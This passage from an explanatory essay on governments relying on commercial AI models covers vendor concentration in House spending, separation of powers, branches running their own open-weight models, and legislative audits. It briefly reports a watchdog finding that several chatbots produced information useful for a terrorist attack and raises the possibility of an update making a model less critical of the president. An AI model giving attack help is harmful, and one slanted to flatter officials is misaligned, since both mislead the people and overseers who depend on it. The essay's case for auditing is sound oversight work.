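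There are also several providers. OpenAI has a discount agreement with GSA until the end of 2028 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), and the House has approved four products. However, approval does not ensure variety. ChatGPT received $100,580 of the $113,740 that the House spent on named AI vendors in the year to March 2026, according to a CNBC analysis reported by Gizmodo. The figures leave out free accounts, and House records do not identify Copilot payments, so actual use may be more varied.

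If every branch uses the same three products, each company still serves all three branches. Separation of persons would be stronger if the courts relied mainly on one company's model and the agencies on another's. But even different models share many errors, and some branch may end up with a weaker model. Schneier and Sanders accept judges choosing their own AI tools, but worry about one company's product dominating the judiciary.

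A publicly owned model removes the company, but it still matters which branch owns the model. Schneier and Sanders note that the French government built a model to help parliament consider amendments. In the bread case, the executive would then supply the tool the assembly used to examine changes to the ministry's powers. A parliament or court could avoid that by running its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained files anyone can download. The developer could not read the copy's work, switch it off or update it without permission, though the original training would still shape its answers.

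Audits can show whether the other remedies are working. FedScoop reports that Congress's watchdog found that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. A legislature's own auditors can therefore test products that the executive also buys, and they could use similar methods to check whether an update had made a model less critical of the president. Wilson (2026) asked Congress for $650,000 to let eight of its support agencies try AI tools, and another $1 million for an independent House office to help staff use approved ones.

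Auditors also need to know which models each branch uses. Neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools, according to Wilson in FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. A judge may have no duty to disclose that AI helped with an opinion. If Miller loses his case, he may never learn that the magistrate and the ministry asked the same model what the law meant.
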